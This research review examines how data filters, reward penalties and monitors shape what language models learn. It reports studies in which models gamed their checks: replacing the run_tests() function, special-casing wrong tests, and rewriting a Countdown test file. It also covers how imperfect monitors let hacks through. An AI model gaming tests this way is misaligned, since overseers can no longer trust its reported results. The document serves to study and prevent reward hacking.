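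Reinforce-Rej is REINFORCE without the prompts on which all four responses were right or all four were wrong. It matched GRPO while staying closer to the starting model in KL divergence. In tests on the LLaMA model, dropping the all-wrong prompts gave the largest improvement, and dropping only the all-correct ones did little. So on all-wrong prompts, discarding the failed responses worked better than giving them a reward of −1.

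Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it discards prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong, but their own tests leave this in doubt. Subtracting the mean reward of each prompt's answers also gives all-wrong answers zero weight, yet REINFORCE with only that change did not improve, and it drifted further from the starting model.

Other experiments suggest that training only on successes makes a model's outputs less varied. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, rewarding only its correct responses in one run and penalising only its wrong ones in another. Rewarding correct responses raised single-attempt accuracy, but the model did worse than before training when given more than eight attempts per problem. Penalising wrong responses led to a similar single-attempt accuracy, and the model matched or beat its starting version at up to 256 attempts.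 With Qwen3-4B, penalising wrong responses led to 94.0% on the MATH test in one attempt, against 93.9% for GRPO, while rewarding correct ones brought no improvement.

Penalties alone proved less reliable in a wider test. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that training on only correct or only wrong responses worked less well than training on both. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text when trained only on wrong responses, probably because each penalty moves probability to other tokens whether or not they make sense. Qwen2.5-7B-Math was most accurate on held-out problems when correct responses had half as much weight as wrong ones.

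### Screening or penalising reward hacks

Developers face the same choice when a monitor flags an output for reward hacking, which means scoring well by means they did not intend. They can screen the output out of training or penalise it. *Steering RL Training* compares the two on Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO for 200 steps on 992 programming problems, with sixteen outputs per problem. The training environment had a loophole that let a program replace run_tests(), the function that checked it, with its own version. Passing the check earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5.

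Before training, the model tried this on 0.09% of problems. Without intervention, it found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models passed only by using their own version of the tests 79% of the time. A flagged program lost the 3 points in the penalty runs and had no effect on the update in the screening runs. The monitors were a perfect one, versions of it with deliberate errors (90% and 70% accurate), a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge. Each combination had three runs.

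With the perfect monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty and rose to 0.9% under screening. The monitor flagged only programs that failed the real tests. Programs that solved the problem and also replaced run_tests() passed the screen, so training reinforced the replacement along with the solution. The penalty made replacing run_tests() less likely whenever it appeared in a wrong program.

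The difference between the penalty and screening was larger with less accurate monitors. With the probe, the penalty held hacking at 0%, but one of three screening runs learned to hack. With the judge, whose accuracy fell to about 50% during training, screening failed to prevent hacking in two of three runs. The penalty still protected against hacking because the judge caught 85–95% of the hacks. Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

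The reward values explain much of this. Early in training the model solves about a fifth of the problems, so a program averages about 1.1 points. The table shows the average push on an output, which is its reward minus that mean. Screened-out outputs get a push of zero, and the mean is held fixed.

| Output | Share flagged | Screening | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 90% | +0.24 | −0.30 |
| Correct program | 10% | +2.16 | +2.10 |
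| Correct program | 50% | +1.20 | +0.90 |

Screening can only weaken the reinforcement of a hack, because hacks that pass the screen still receive 3.5 points. The penalty can reverse it, but it also makes wrongly flagged programs less likely. At equal monitor accuracy, the screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems than the penalised models (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

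A penalty discourages hacking only if it is large enough. On a problem that the model can't solve, the average is only 0.5 points, and the hack in the table gets a push of +0.30 under either method. This happened in one penalty run with the 90% accurate monitor, which ended with a high rate of hacking. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a penalty of 4 points would have made hacking unprofitable there, but it would also have penalised wrongly flagged programs more heavily.

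Screening can also fail. In one run with the judge, the model's responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge made many more mistakes, and it began to screen out nearly everything. The few hacks that got through then made up most of each update, and hacking became common within a few steps. The exact rates are uncertain because each combination had only three runs, and most runs ended either clean or with 40–60% hacking. The comparison also used GRPO, where ordinary wrong answers kept their negative weights, so it measures the effect of ignoring hacks rather than all failures.

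## What gets through a filter besides what it tests?

A filter usually tests one property of an output, such as whether the last line matches an answer key, but fine-tuning makes every token of an output that passes more probable. If a solution is 2,000 tokens long and its answer is five tokens, training also reinforces the 1,995 tokens that the filter didn't check.

Much of the text that a filter passes without testing does no harm. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions begin by restating the question, and this has no effect on the answer. About 30% of the survivors then begin the same way, and training on them leaves the habit about as common as before, apart from random drift. The share rises if solutions with the habit pass more often than those without it. It also rises if the survivors come from a different model, or from the same model under a different prompt, where the habit was already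 more common.

### Lucky passes

Bad reasoning can reach the right answer, and it does so more often when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of questions, gets all of those right, and guesses on the rest.

| Type of question | Chance that a guess is right | Pass rate | Share of survivors that guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | about 0% | 30% | about 0% |
| Five options | 20% | 44% | 32% |
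| Five options, informed guess | 30% | 51% | 41% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 65% | 54% |

The 30% figure for informed guesses comes from Zelikman and colleagues, who note that simple rules, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, score about that on CommonsenseQA without any reasoning. They warn that yes/no questions let many poor rationales through STaR's filter, and leave open how to remove those rationales.

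The appendix to the STaR paper includes bad rationales with correct answers. One question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model's rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is "tree", which is correct. In another question, a man waits for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale supports the airport, but the final answer is "train station", which matches the key. This example came from a run where some training examples included the hint, and the model had apparently learned that the answer always matches the hint, regardless of the reasoning.

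More rounds of filtering remove a grader's random errors but not its consistent ones. Similarly, they reduce guessing only if the questions change. If each round uses new yes/no questions and the model learns exactly how often the survivors guessed, the share of survivors that guessed falls from 54% to 37% to 23% over three rounds. If the questions are the same each round, the share stays at 54%.

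When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in STaR to 0.5 or 0.7, which made the samples more varied, the model reached more right answers by wrong reasoning. On addition, its written working gradually became meaningless and its accuracy stopped improving.

Sound reasoning still passes more often than guessing, so filtering should improve reasoning on average, and there is some evidence that it did. Twenty crowdworkers each ranked rationales for ten questions, drawn from 50 that the model answered correctly both before and after STaR. They were 30% more likely to rank the rationale from after STaR above the earlier one (p = 0.039).

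A pass/fail reward also gives full marks to a solution that passes by luck. *FAPO* (2025), which proposes a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning, used a language model to check correct solutions from several models and judged the reasoning unreliable in 20–40% of them. In a simulation of training, that share stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tested for guesses by removing the last tenth of the reasoning in a correct solution and having the model write a new ending. Some of the new endings were wrong, and the paper concludes that short correct solutions in particular often contain poor reasoning. The same test on failed solutions showed that a substantial fraction had been on the right path. A filter merely discards the good reasoning in those solutions, whereas a method that penalises failures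 makes the model less likely to produce it.

A filter that examines the reasoning can catch more errors than one that checks only the final answer. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to check solutions step by step by training on written-out checks. One filter kept a check if its final verdict was right, and a stricter one required the verdict on every step to match a known label. The stricter filter kept 65,000 examples, compared with 128,000 for the other, but training on them produced a substantially better checker. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for models that compare two responses. Training on the verdict alone made the models' stated reasons worse than before training, while scoring the reasons as well made them better.

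### Perfect labels and more hacking

A model can learn to cheat even from outputs that contain no cheating, as the LessWrong users ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on coding problems whose prompts included the test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so a program can pass every test only by including a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

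1. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, a language model acting as judge classed 28% of the programs as hacks.
2. The team sampled ten programs per problem, discarded the hacks and kept one of the others at random. This gave 146 examples.
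3. They fine-tuned the model on those examples with the system prompt deleted.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. The team varied the filter and the deletion of the prompt.

| Training examples | System prompt kept | System prompt deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Only honest programs | less hacking than the original model | more hacking than the original model |
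| Only hacks | slightly more hacking than honest programs with the prompt deleted | the most hacking |

Training on honest programs with the prompt deleted therefore produced nearly as much hacking as training on actual hacks with the prompt kept. This similarity is less striking given that a model trained on hacks alongside an instruction to hack can learn to hack only when instructed.

The team blames the reasoning that came before the programs. The model mentions a test case in half of the surviving traces, states an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and points out a wrong test in 20%. In one trace, where the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, the model notices that the expected answer is wrong, considers adding a condition to work around it, and then writes a correct program. The judge passed the program, and fine-tuning reinforced both the program and the thought of working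 around the test. Most traces were milder. Of ten chosen at random, the team found two clearly suspicious, one borderline, and seven that looked innocent.

A model that reproduced the surviving outputs exactly would often think about passing the tests but never hack. If a model hacks more after this training, it must have learned those thoughts more readily than the restraint that followed them. Suppose that under the system prompt 60% of outputs contain such thoughts, 40% of those go on to hack, and no others do. The filter removes 24 of every 100 outputs, and 36 of the remaining 76, or 47%, contain such thoughts. Suppose also that without the system prompt the model has these thoughts 10% of the time and acts on them at the same 40% rate, so it hacks 4% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the share of outputs with such thoughts to 47% and the 40% rate does not change, the model hacks 19%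 of the time. Training would have to cut the 40% to about 8% to return hacking to 4%.

This arithmetic also fits the results on other models. The team fine-tuned several OpenAI models on the same honest programs from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. If 90% of a model's outputs already include reasoning about passing the tests, training it to imitate survivors will lower that share, because only 47% of the survivors include such reasoning. For every model, though, deleting the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

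### Other explanations for the result

The judge may have let some hacks through. The team read a large part of the 146 examples, searched for telltale words, and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. A few more could remain, but they would have been in the training set whether or not the team deleted the system prompt, and hacking fell when the prompt stayed in. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge, where the model picked between an honest program and a special-cased one.

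Filtering may also have changed the mix of problems. If it mostly removed problems that invite hacking, the remaining outputs would come from problems where the model might consider a hack but would never carry it out. Sampling ten programs per problem limits this effect, because a problem drops out only if all ten are hacks.

A third candidate is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even though the text has no visible connection to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a preference for an animal passed between copies of a model through faithful paraphrases of other text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the animal and by 18.1 when the text contradicted the preference. Evidence that subliminal learning works between different models is mixed, so the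 extra hacking in GPT-4o and the other models counts against it as the whole explanation. It may add to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where hacking rose most.

The change of prompt matters most. Deleting an instruction from the stored examples teaches a model to behave without the instruction as it had behaved with it, and the filter removed only the most visible part of that behaviour. The reinforced reasoning is part of the same explanation, because the prompt put thoughts about tests into the outputs and the filter did not check the reasoning that contained them. Fine-tuning on the programs alone would test whether the reasoning is responsible. If hacking still rose, something other than the reasoning must have caused the rise. Because the change of prompt matters so much, the result is weak evidence about why current commercial models hack, and ariana_azarbal and colleagues say that this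 mechanism is almost certainly not the cause.

### Reasoning written towards a known answer

STaR's rationalisation step also changes the prompt by showing the model the answer, then deletes the hint. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of showing the answer. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote solutions to 935 mathematics problems, once from the problem alone and once after being shown the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The team applied the same filter to both sets, keeping only solutions with correct answers, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

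On the competition problems of MATH-500, the model scored 95.2% before any fine-tuning. A copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, and a copy trained on solutions written towards the answer scored 78.9%. On problems from the AIME, a harder competition, the two copies scored 71.7% and 44.4%. The solutions written towards the answer were shorter, but length did not cause the drop, since training on the other solutions cut to matching lengths still gave a score of 95.0%.

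Asking the model to write towards the answer lowered the score more than showing it the answer did. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, the score was 90.7%, and under two more neutral instructions it was 93.7% and 94.3%. The worst solutions to train on stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. A copy fine-tuned on these alone scored 64.2%, against 86.2% for a copy trained on the rest. The habit also carried over to problems where the model was not shown the answer. On these, the copy trained on solutions written towards the answer stated its own answer early in 48.7% of its solutions, against 36.5% for the comparison copy.

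Hints raised accuracy in STaR, which seems to contradict this. But much of the gain came on multiple-choice questions, where Lee and colleagues found no loss, and on sums that the starting model almost never got right, so there was little good reasoning for the hints to displace.

### Countdown-Code

In the perfect-labels study, the survivors contained thoughts of cheating but no cheats. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a few cheats pass the filter. Its task is based on the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model can edit two files, one for its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can solve the puzzle, or it can make the test pass by rewriting the test or changing the puzzle's numbers. A separate check against the original puzzle shows which it did.

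Nobody deliberately added cheats to the training data. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 puzzle solutions, and when it couldn't find a valid one, it occasionally changed the test so that any solution would pass. On a puzzle it couldn't solve, only a cheat could pass. The team followed common practice and kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or some 190, were cheats.

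The team studied eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Under GRPO alone, with the test result and correct formatting as the reward, two learned to cheat and six improved at the puzzles. The team then fine-tuned those six on o4-mini's filtered solutions and repeated the GRPO training. The models almost never cheated at the start of GRPO, so a check at that point would have found little wrong. Cheating then emerged within about 100 steps, though how much depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B cheated most, ending at 96.3% of puzzles when it took its most probable answer and 85.0% when it sampled. Qwen3-8B also cheated most of the time, two smaller models stayed under 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated.

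Two controls support the view that the cheats in the filtered set caused the later cheating. In the first, the team removed the cheats, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, and ran the same GRPO training. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tried. In the second, they fine-tuned three of the 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 solutions with 5%, 10% or 20% cheats. All three models started cheating earlier when the set contained more cheats. The final cheating rate in Llama-3.2-3B was about 80% at every level, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with 5% cheats and roughly 50% with 10% or 20%.

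Fine-tuning also taught Qwen2.5-7B a particular way to cheat. It nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat through GRPO alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B also cheated in another way on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by returning the answers that the visible tests expected. It cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed those tests before any of this training, and in 38% afterwards.

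### Would a graded reward leak less?

A finer score for the same property would not stop any of these leaks. A grader that looks only at the answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess the same mark, whether it grades pass/fail or on a scale. Countdown-Code also shows that reinforcement learning can make a leak much worse. Under GRPO, which gives failures a negative weight, Qwen2.5-7B went from almost never cheating to almost always cheating, because a cheat earned the same reward as a solution and an honest failure earned less.

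A graded reward helps when the grade reflects the unwanted property. When Khalifa and colleagues cut the reward for a cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, cheating in Qwen2.5-7B fell below 20%, and larger cuts worked better. This required a cheat detector, and they got even better results by using such a check once to filter the fine-tuning data. In the comparison of screening and penalties on Qwen3-4B, the penalty worked better when the detector made mistakes, but both methods relied on a detector.

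Negative weights could reduce leaks in the perfect-labels setting, where failures contain more of the unwanted reasoning than survivors. In the worked example, 60 of every 100 outputs contain thoughts about passing the tests, and 24 of those 60 hack. Fine-tuning on the survivors gives the other 36, which are honest, a weight of 1 each. If honest programs instead get a reward of 1 and hacks get 0, subtracting the mean reward of 0.76 gives them weights of +0.24 and −0.76 respectively. The 60 outputs then have a total weight of 36 × 0.24 − 24 × 0.76 = −9.6, so the first training step makes thoughts about the tests less common instead of more.

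A graded reward loses its advantage over plain filtering if the outputs come from the prompt used in training. Without the system prompt, 10 outputs in 100 contain the thoughts and 4 of those 10 hack, so 6 of the 96 outputs that pass the filter contain them, and plain filtering also makes the thoughts rarer. On this account, the leak comes from training on outputs sampled with another prompt or from another model, and a graded reward seems safer partly because reinforcement learning usually samples from the policy it is training.

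A direct test would reuse the ten programs per problem from the perfect-labels study. One copy of the model would train on a sample of the honest programs, a second on all the programs with weights centred on the mean, and a third on the honest programs with their reasoning removed. The researchers would repeat all three with programs written under the ordinary prompt, and compare copies at an equal KL divergence from the starting model so that a method couldn't appear to hack less just because it had trained less. They would measure the hack rate on new problems and the share of traces that mention passing the tests. If the second copy hacked less than the first only when the programs came from the hack-encouraging prompt, the benefit would come from using the failures to correct for programs sampled under a different prompt. If it hacked less under both prompts, training on all the programs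 with centred weights would have a more general advantage, which the worked example doesn't predict.

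## How far does natural selection describe a training filter?

In the basic form of reinforcement learning, the training program collects a model's outputs, scores them afterwards and changes the weights so that the better ones become more likely. Ringer argues in a blog post that the common comparison to teaching a dog to sit by rewarding it with biscuits misdescribes this process, because nothing reaches the model when an output scores well. Ringer instead compares it to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing those that don't. This produces dogs that sit on command without giving any of them a biscuit.

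Breeding describes a filter more closely than it describes REINFORCE or GRPO, because a filter discards whatever fails. The comparison also changes what to expect from training. A dog trained with biscuits may come to want biscuits, whereas a dog bred to sit will sit for whatever reason its ancestors did. Ringer's example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved it to the left, the agent still ran right. Running right had earned as much reward as heading for the coin, so training had favoured both.

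Comparing reward to a dog biscuit can explain CoinRun too. If a dog gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the right answer to a sum, and the answer is always 6, the dog will learn to put its paw on 6. A biscuit also never enters the dog's brain, but its taste sets off signals that change the brain, much as an update changes a model's weights. The difference is that a dog can see and remember biscuits, so it can expect one. A model's input doesn't normally include its score, so any expectation of reward has to come from somewhere else, such as the prompt in the perfect-labels study that threatened the model with no reward.

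Ringer uses the distinction to separate two ways that training on human approval could produce deception. First, people may approve deceptive outputs by mistake, and training then reinforces those outputs whatever the model's goals are. Breeding explains this case without assuming the model has any goal. Second, training may produce a model that pursues an internal goal closely tied to approval, and deception serves that goal.

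### Variation, fitness and heredity

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are enough for evolution by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich restate them in *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on whether AI systems evolve: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring inherit the traits that caused those differences. The conditions don't require DNA or living things, and biologists have applied them to languages and computer programs.

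Natural selection requires variation, differences in survival, and heredity, and a training filter can meet all three conditions. Sampling supplies the variation, because the model gives different outputs to the same prompt. Some outputs pass the filter more often than others. Fine-tuning supplies the heredity, because the retrained model writes more text like the outputs that passed.

Natural selection requires variation, differences in fitness and heredity, and a training filter can lack any of them. STaR doesn't sample, so its attempts at a question don't vary and its filter can only select among questions. If every output passes, all have equal fitness and only random drift remains. And if an output passes by luck, the model trained on it doesn't inherit that luck.

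Where the conditions hold, some results from population genetics apply almost unchanged. Exact learning behaves like asexual reproduction without mutation. An output's probability of passing corresponds to its fitness, and each round multiplies the output's share by that probability.

*Some Genetic Problems in Natural Populations*, by Crow and Kimura, derives the geneticist R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's fitness rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Russo's formula is the same result for a filter. It gives the gain from one round of filtering as the variance of the pass probabilities divided by the square of their mean.

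Fisher's theorem assumes that each type's fitness stays constant. Crow and Kimura give a counterexample in which a gene loses its advantage as it spreads. At frequency x, its fitness is proportional to 1 − 2x, while the rival gene's fitness is 0. Selection raises x to one half, but the population's average fitness peaks when x is one quarter and then falls.

Best-of-n has this property, because an output's chance of winning depends on the other outputs it is compared with. In the earlier example of safe outputs and gambles, repeated best-of-4 settles at about 55% safe outputs. A model that started at 90% safe would move to that mix, and its average score would fall from 0.57 to 0.48.

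### The Price equation for a filter

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 for the change in the average of any trait between two generations. Gardner (2020) derives it from definitions alone in *Price's equation made clear*, and the derivation for a filter is short.

Take one prompt. Let π(y) be the share of the model's outputs that are y, and let z(y) be the amount of some trait in y, such as 1 if the output restates the question and 0 if it doesn't. Let q(y) be the probability that y passes, and t the overall pass rate. One round of exact learning multiplies each output's share by w(y) = q(y)/t, which is its fitness relative to the average. Since t is the average of q, the average of w is 1. The change in the average trait is therefore

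Σ π(y)·w(y)·z(y) − Σ π(y)·z(y) = E[wz] − E[w]·E[z] = Cov(w, z) = Cov(q, z) / t,

where E is an average over the model's outputs and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. A trait's average shifts by its covariance with passing, divided by the pass rate.

Suppose 20% of outputs have a trait, and they pass 80% of the time, while the rest pass 50% of the time.

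| | Share of outputs | Chance of passing | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Without it | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| All outputs | 100% | 56% | 56% |

The trait's share among survivors is 16/56, or 28.6%. The covariance between having the trait and passing the filter is 0.16 − 0.20 × 0.56 = 0.048. Dividing this by the overall pass rate of 0.56 gives 0.086, the rise in the trait's share from 20% to 28.6%. The share reaches 39% after a second round and 51% after a third.

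For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(a − b), where p is the share of outputs that have it and a and b are the pass rates with and without it. A trait that no output has can't spread, however useful it would be, and a rare one spreads slowly at first. At the pass rates in the table, a trait in 1% of outputs gains 0.6 percentage points in one round, while a trait in half of them gains 11.5.

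For a given gap in pass rates, a strict filter selects more strongly, because the change in a trait's frequency is inversely proportional to the overall pass rate. If 20% of outputs have a trait, and they pass 8% of the time while the others pass 5% of the time, the trait's share rises to 28.6% among the outputs that pass. With pass rates of 80% and 77%, it rises only to 20.6%.

The same equation covers graded rewards. In an idealised policy gradient where each output's share can change independently, the average value of a trait changes at a rate equal to the trait's covariance with the reward. So training on a graded reward and training on a filter favour different traits. If a habit raises the scores of good essays from 0.80 to 0.95, it covaries with the score and spreads under a graded reward. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes those essays with or without the habit, so the habit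 doesn't spread.

A trait can spread under selection without being the reason its carriers were selected. From 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

### What survivors don't pass on

The complete Price equation has a second term:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E[w·Δz],

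where Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. Biologists call the two parts selection and transmission. Exact learning makes transmission zero, because the retrained model's outputs have exactly the survivors' traits.

Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, stresses that the covariance fully describes selection but may not describe the response to it, because the response depends on heredity. The gambles show how much selection and response can differ. With the score as the trait, best-of-8 raises the average from 0.47 among all outputs to 0.82 among the winners, so selection contributes +0.35. The retrained model averages 0.41, so transmission contributes −0.41.

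The perfect-labels study has the same structure. In the worked example based on it, 24% of the outputs sampled under the hack-encouraging prompt were hacks. The filter removed them all, so selection contributed −24 percentage points. The retrained model hacked 19% of the time when prompted without the encouragement, so transmission contributed +19 points.

### The trait-hitchhiking experiments

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to language models. They call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but training still makes it more or less common. All of their experiments used GRPO, so the results are relevant to filters only through the shared mathematics.

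In one experiment, a simulated policy chose among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Each answer had a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to earn reward. Some answers also had a marker that did not affect reward. Over 2,000 updates, the marker spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was less common among them.

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on four-option arithmetic questions. One run had no hints. In the others, each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After training, the team gave each model 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how often changing the hint changed the answer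 to match.

Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained without hints or with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time.

The covariance explains this pattern if the model can't do the sums and has to guess. If the hint is correct half the time, answers that follow it pass 50% of the time. Answers that depart from it pass only when the hint is wrong and the guess among the other three options is right, which happens 17% of the time. If the hint is correct 25% of the time, both kinds of answer pass 25% of the time and the covariance is zero.

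A filter would also favour following the hint. If the model starts by following it 25% of the time, one round of exact learning on the pooled survivors raises that to 50%, a second to 75% and a third to 90%.

Following a hint that is usually right helps the model pass, so this trait isn't a side effect of selection, as floppy ears were. In the experiment, rewarding correct answers taught the model to defer to the hint, because that was the easiest way to answer correctly. As in CoinRun, the training data didn't separate deference from correctness.

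For the third experiment, the team examined a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. They tracked 15 features through 20 updates on the GSM8K word problems. Before training, five were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers and five with neither. The first group generally rose, the second generally fell, and the third stayed near its starting level overall. Most of the change happened by about the fifth update, though accuracy kept improving. The team trained only the layers above the one they measured, so that a given text always produced the same features and transmission was zero.

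In both experiments on language models, the covariance closely matched the measured change. On the arithmetic questions, the average estimate at the end of training was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means the model always copies the hint. For the internal features, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98.

This agreement shows only that Soubki and colleagues sampled enough outputs. They calculated an output's fitness by dividing its probability after an update by its probability before, and with fitness defined that way, the equation holds by algebra. They say the equation accounts for changes that have already happened and can't forecast a training run.

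Biologists have made a similar complaint, comparing the equation to a footballer's promise to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. The equation defines selection, but predictions require further assumptions about how a particular population works.

For a filter, developers can forecast the next model's traits with one such assumption, that learning is exact. The fitness q(y)/t depends only on the starting model and the filter, so they can compute the covariance, and from it the forecast, before they train anything. Any difference between the forecast and the retrained model's traits measures how much fine-tuning changed besides copying the survivors. Soubki and colleagues didn't test this, because they used no filter.

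### Hard, soft and truncation selection

Biologists distinguish hard from soft selection, terms that Wade traces to the geneticist Bruce Wallace. They use the terms in two related senses, each matching a different choice in filter design.

Natural selection can apply a fixed standard or a relative one. Frozen Evolution's *IV.2 All types of selection can exist in two basic forms*, a page from an online text on evolutionary biology, gives an example of hard selection, in which every adult under 30 kg dies. If the lightest quarter die whatever they weigh, selection is soft. A population can escape hard selection by growing past 30 kg, but it can't escape soft selection, because there is always a lightest quarter. Among training filters, a threshold filter is hard and best-of-n is soft.

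The 2021 review *The ecological causes and consequences of hard and soft selection* adds that soft selection generally affects which individuals survive but not how many, while hard selection can cause a population to decline sharply. Best-of-n and threshold filters differ in the same way, but the consequences are milder than extinction because a model can still answer a prompt even if all its outputs for that prompt fail the filter.

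In the second sense, hard and soft selection differ in how much each local group contributes to the next generation. In Wade's account, a group under soft selection contributes a fixed number of members however many die, while under hard selection a group with more survivors contributes more. If each prompt is a group, pooling all the outputs that pass the filter is hard selection, and giving every prompt equal weight is soft selection. Training with a fixed threshold and equal weight per prompt is therefore hard in the first sense and soft in the second.

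Wade splits the covariance into parts within and between groups, and the two can have opposite signs. Suppose a model often skips the written working on an easy prompt but rarely on a hard one, and skipping it lowers the chance of passing on both.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that skip the working | 80% | 20% |
| Pass rate when skipping | 88% | 2% |
| Pass rate when showing it | 98% | 12% |
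| Share of survivors that skip | 78% | 4% |

Before filtering, half of the outputs skip the working, averaged over the two prompts. After filtering, the share is 41% if the training set weights the prompts equally, but 71% if it pools all the survivors, because the easy prompt supplies 90% of them. Selection within prompts contributes −3 percentage points to the rise from 50% to 71%, and selection between prompts contributes +24.

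In a wild population, both parts count as evolution because the groups that grow send out more migrants. A model doesn't choose its prompts, and if it learned each prompt's survivors exactly, it would skip the working less often on both prompts and the +24 would have no effect. The +24 matters only because real models generalise. A model that has mostly seen text without working might skip the working on a new prompt of middling difficulty.

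Breeders of animals and plants often use truncation selection. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, a simulation study, defines this as selection in which only the top few per cent reproduce, and everyone above the cut has the same expected number of offspring. A filter that keeps the best five answers in a pool works the same way. The study compares truncation with proportional selection, in which an individual's expected number of offspring is proportional to its total payoff. Russo's random filter is proportional selection.

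Truncation keeps the highest-scoring outputs in a pool, so it gives the highest possible average score for the fraction kept. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-4 also keeps a quarter of the outputs, but they average only 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, because a strong output is dropped if its group contains a stronger one, while a weaker output can be kept from a weaker group.

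### Where the comparison breaks down

Gardner lists four elements of any selection process: the unit that survives or doesn't, the arena in which units compete, the character that may change, and the target, meaning the quantity that counts as fitness. The table applies them to a dairy herd and, in two ways, to a filter.

| Element | Dairy herd | Filter, counting outputs | Filter, counting models |
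|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One cow | One output | One version of the model |
| Arena | The herd | Outputs to one prompt, or to all | Versions that developers compare |
| Character | Milk yield | Any trait of an output | Any tendency of a model |
| Target | Number of offspring | Share of the training set | Whether developers build on it |

Gardner reserves "natural selection" for cases where the unit is a living organism and the target is its Darwinian fitness. By that definition, a filter performs selection but not natural selection. Within a round, only outputs compete. One version of a model replaces another only when developers decide to keep it, and they may judge it by tests unrelated to the filter.

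Gardner's derivation assigns each offspring to one parent, but outputs don't leave offspring. Under exact learning, each short answer can still count as its own parent. But a long essay almost never appears twice, and the retrained model's next essay draws on all the survivors at once, as well as on everything the model learned in pre-training. Boudry and Friederich note that when traits spread between members of the same generation, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection explains less.

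Ringer's 100 dogs differ in their genes, and breeding changes which genes are common. A hundred outputs from one model all come from the same weights and differ only because tokens are sampled randomly. Training on the ones that pass a filter is closer to recording 100 attempts by one dog and then altering its brain to make the successful attempts more likely.

A gradient step moves all the trainable weights at once in a direction that makes the outputs that passed the filter more probable. Genetic mutations, by contrast, arise without regard to whether they help, and selection then favours the ones that do. Boudry and Friederich treat natural selection as a matter of degree and count directed change as a departure from the standard Darwinian case.

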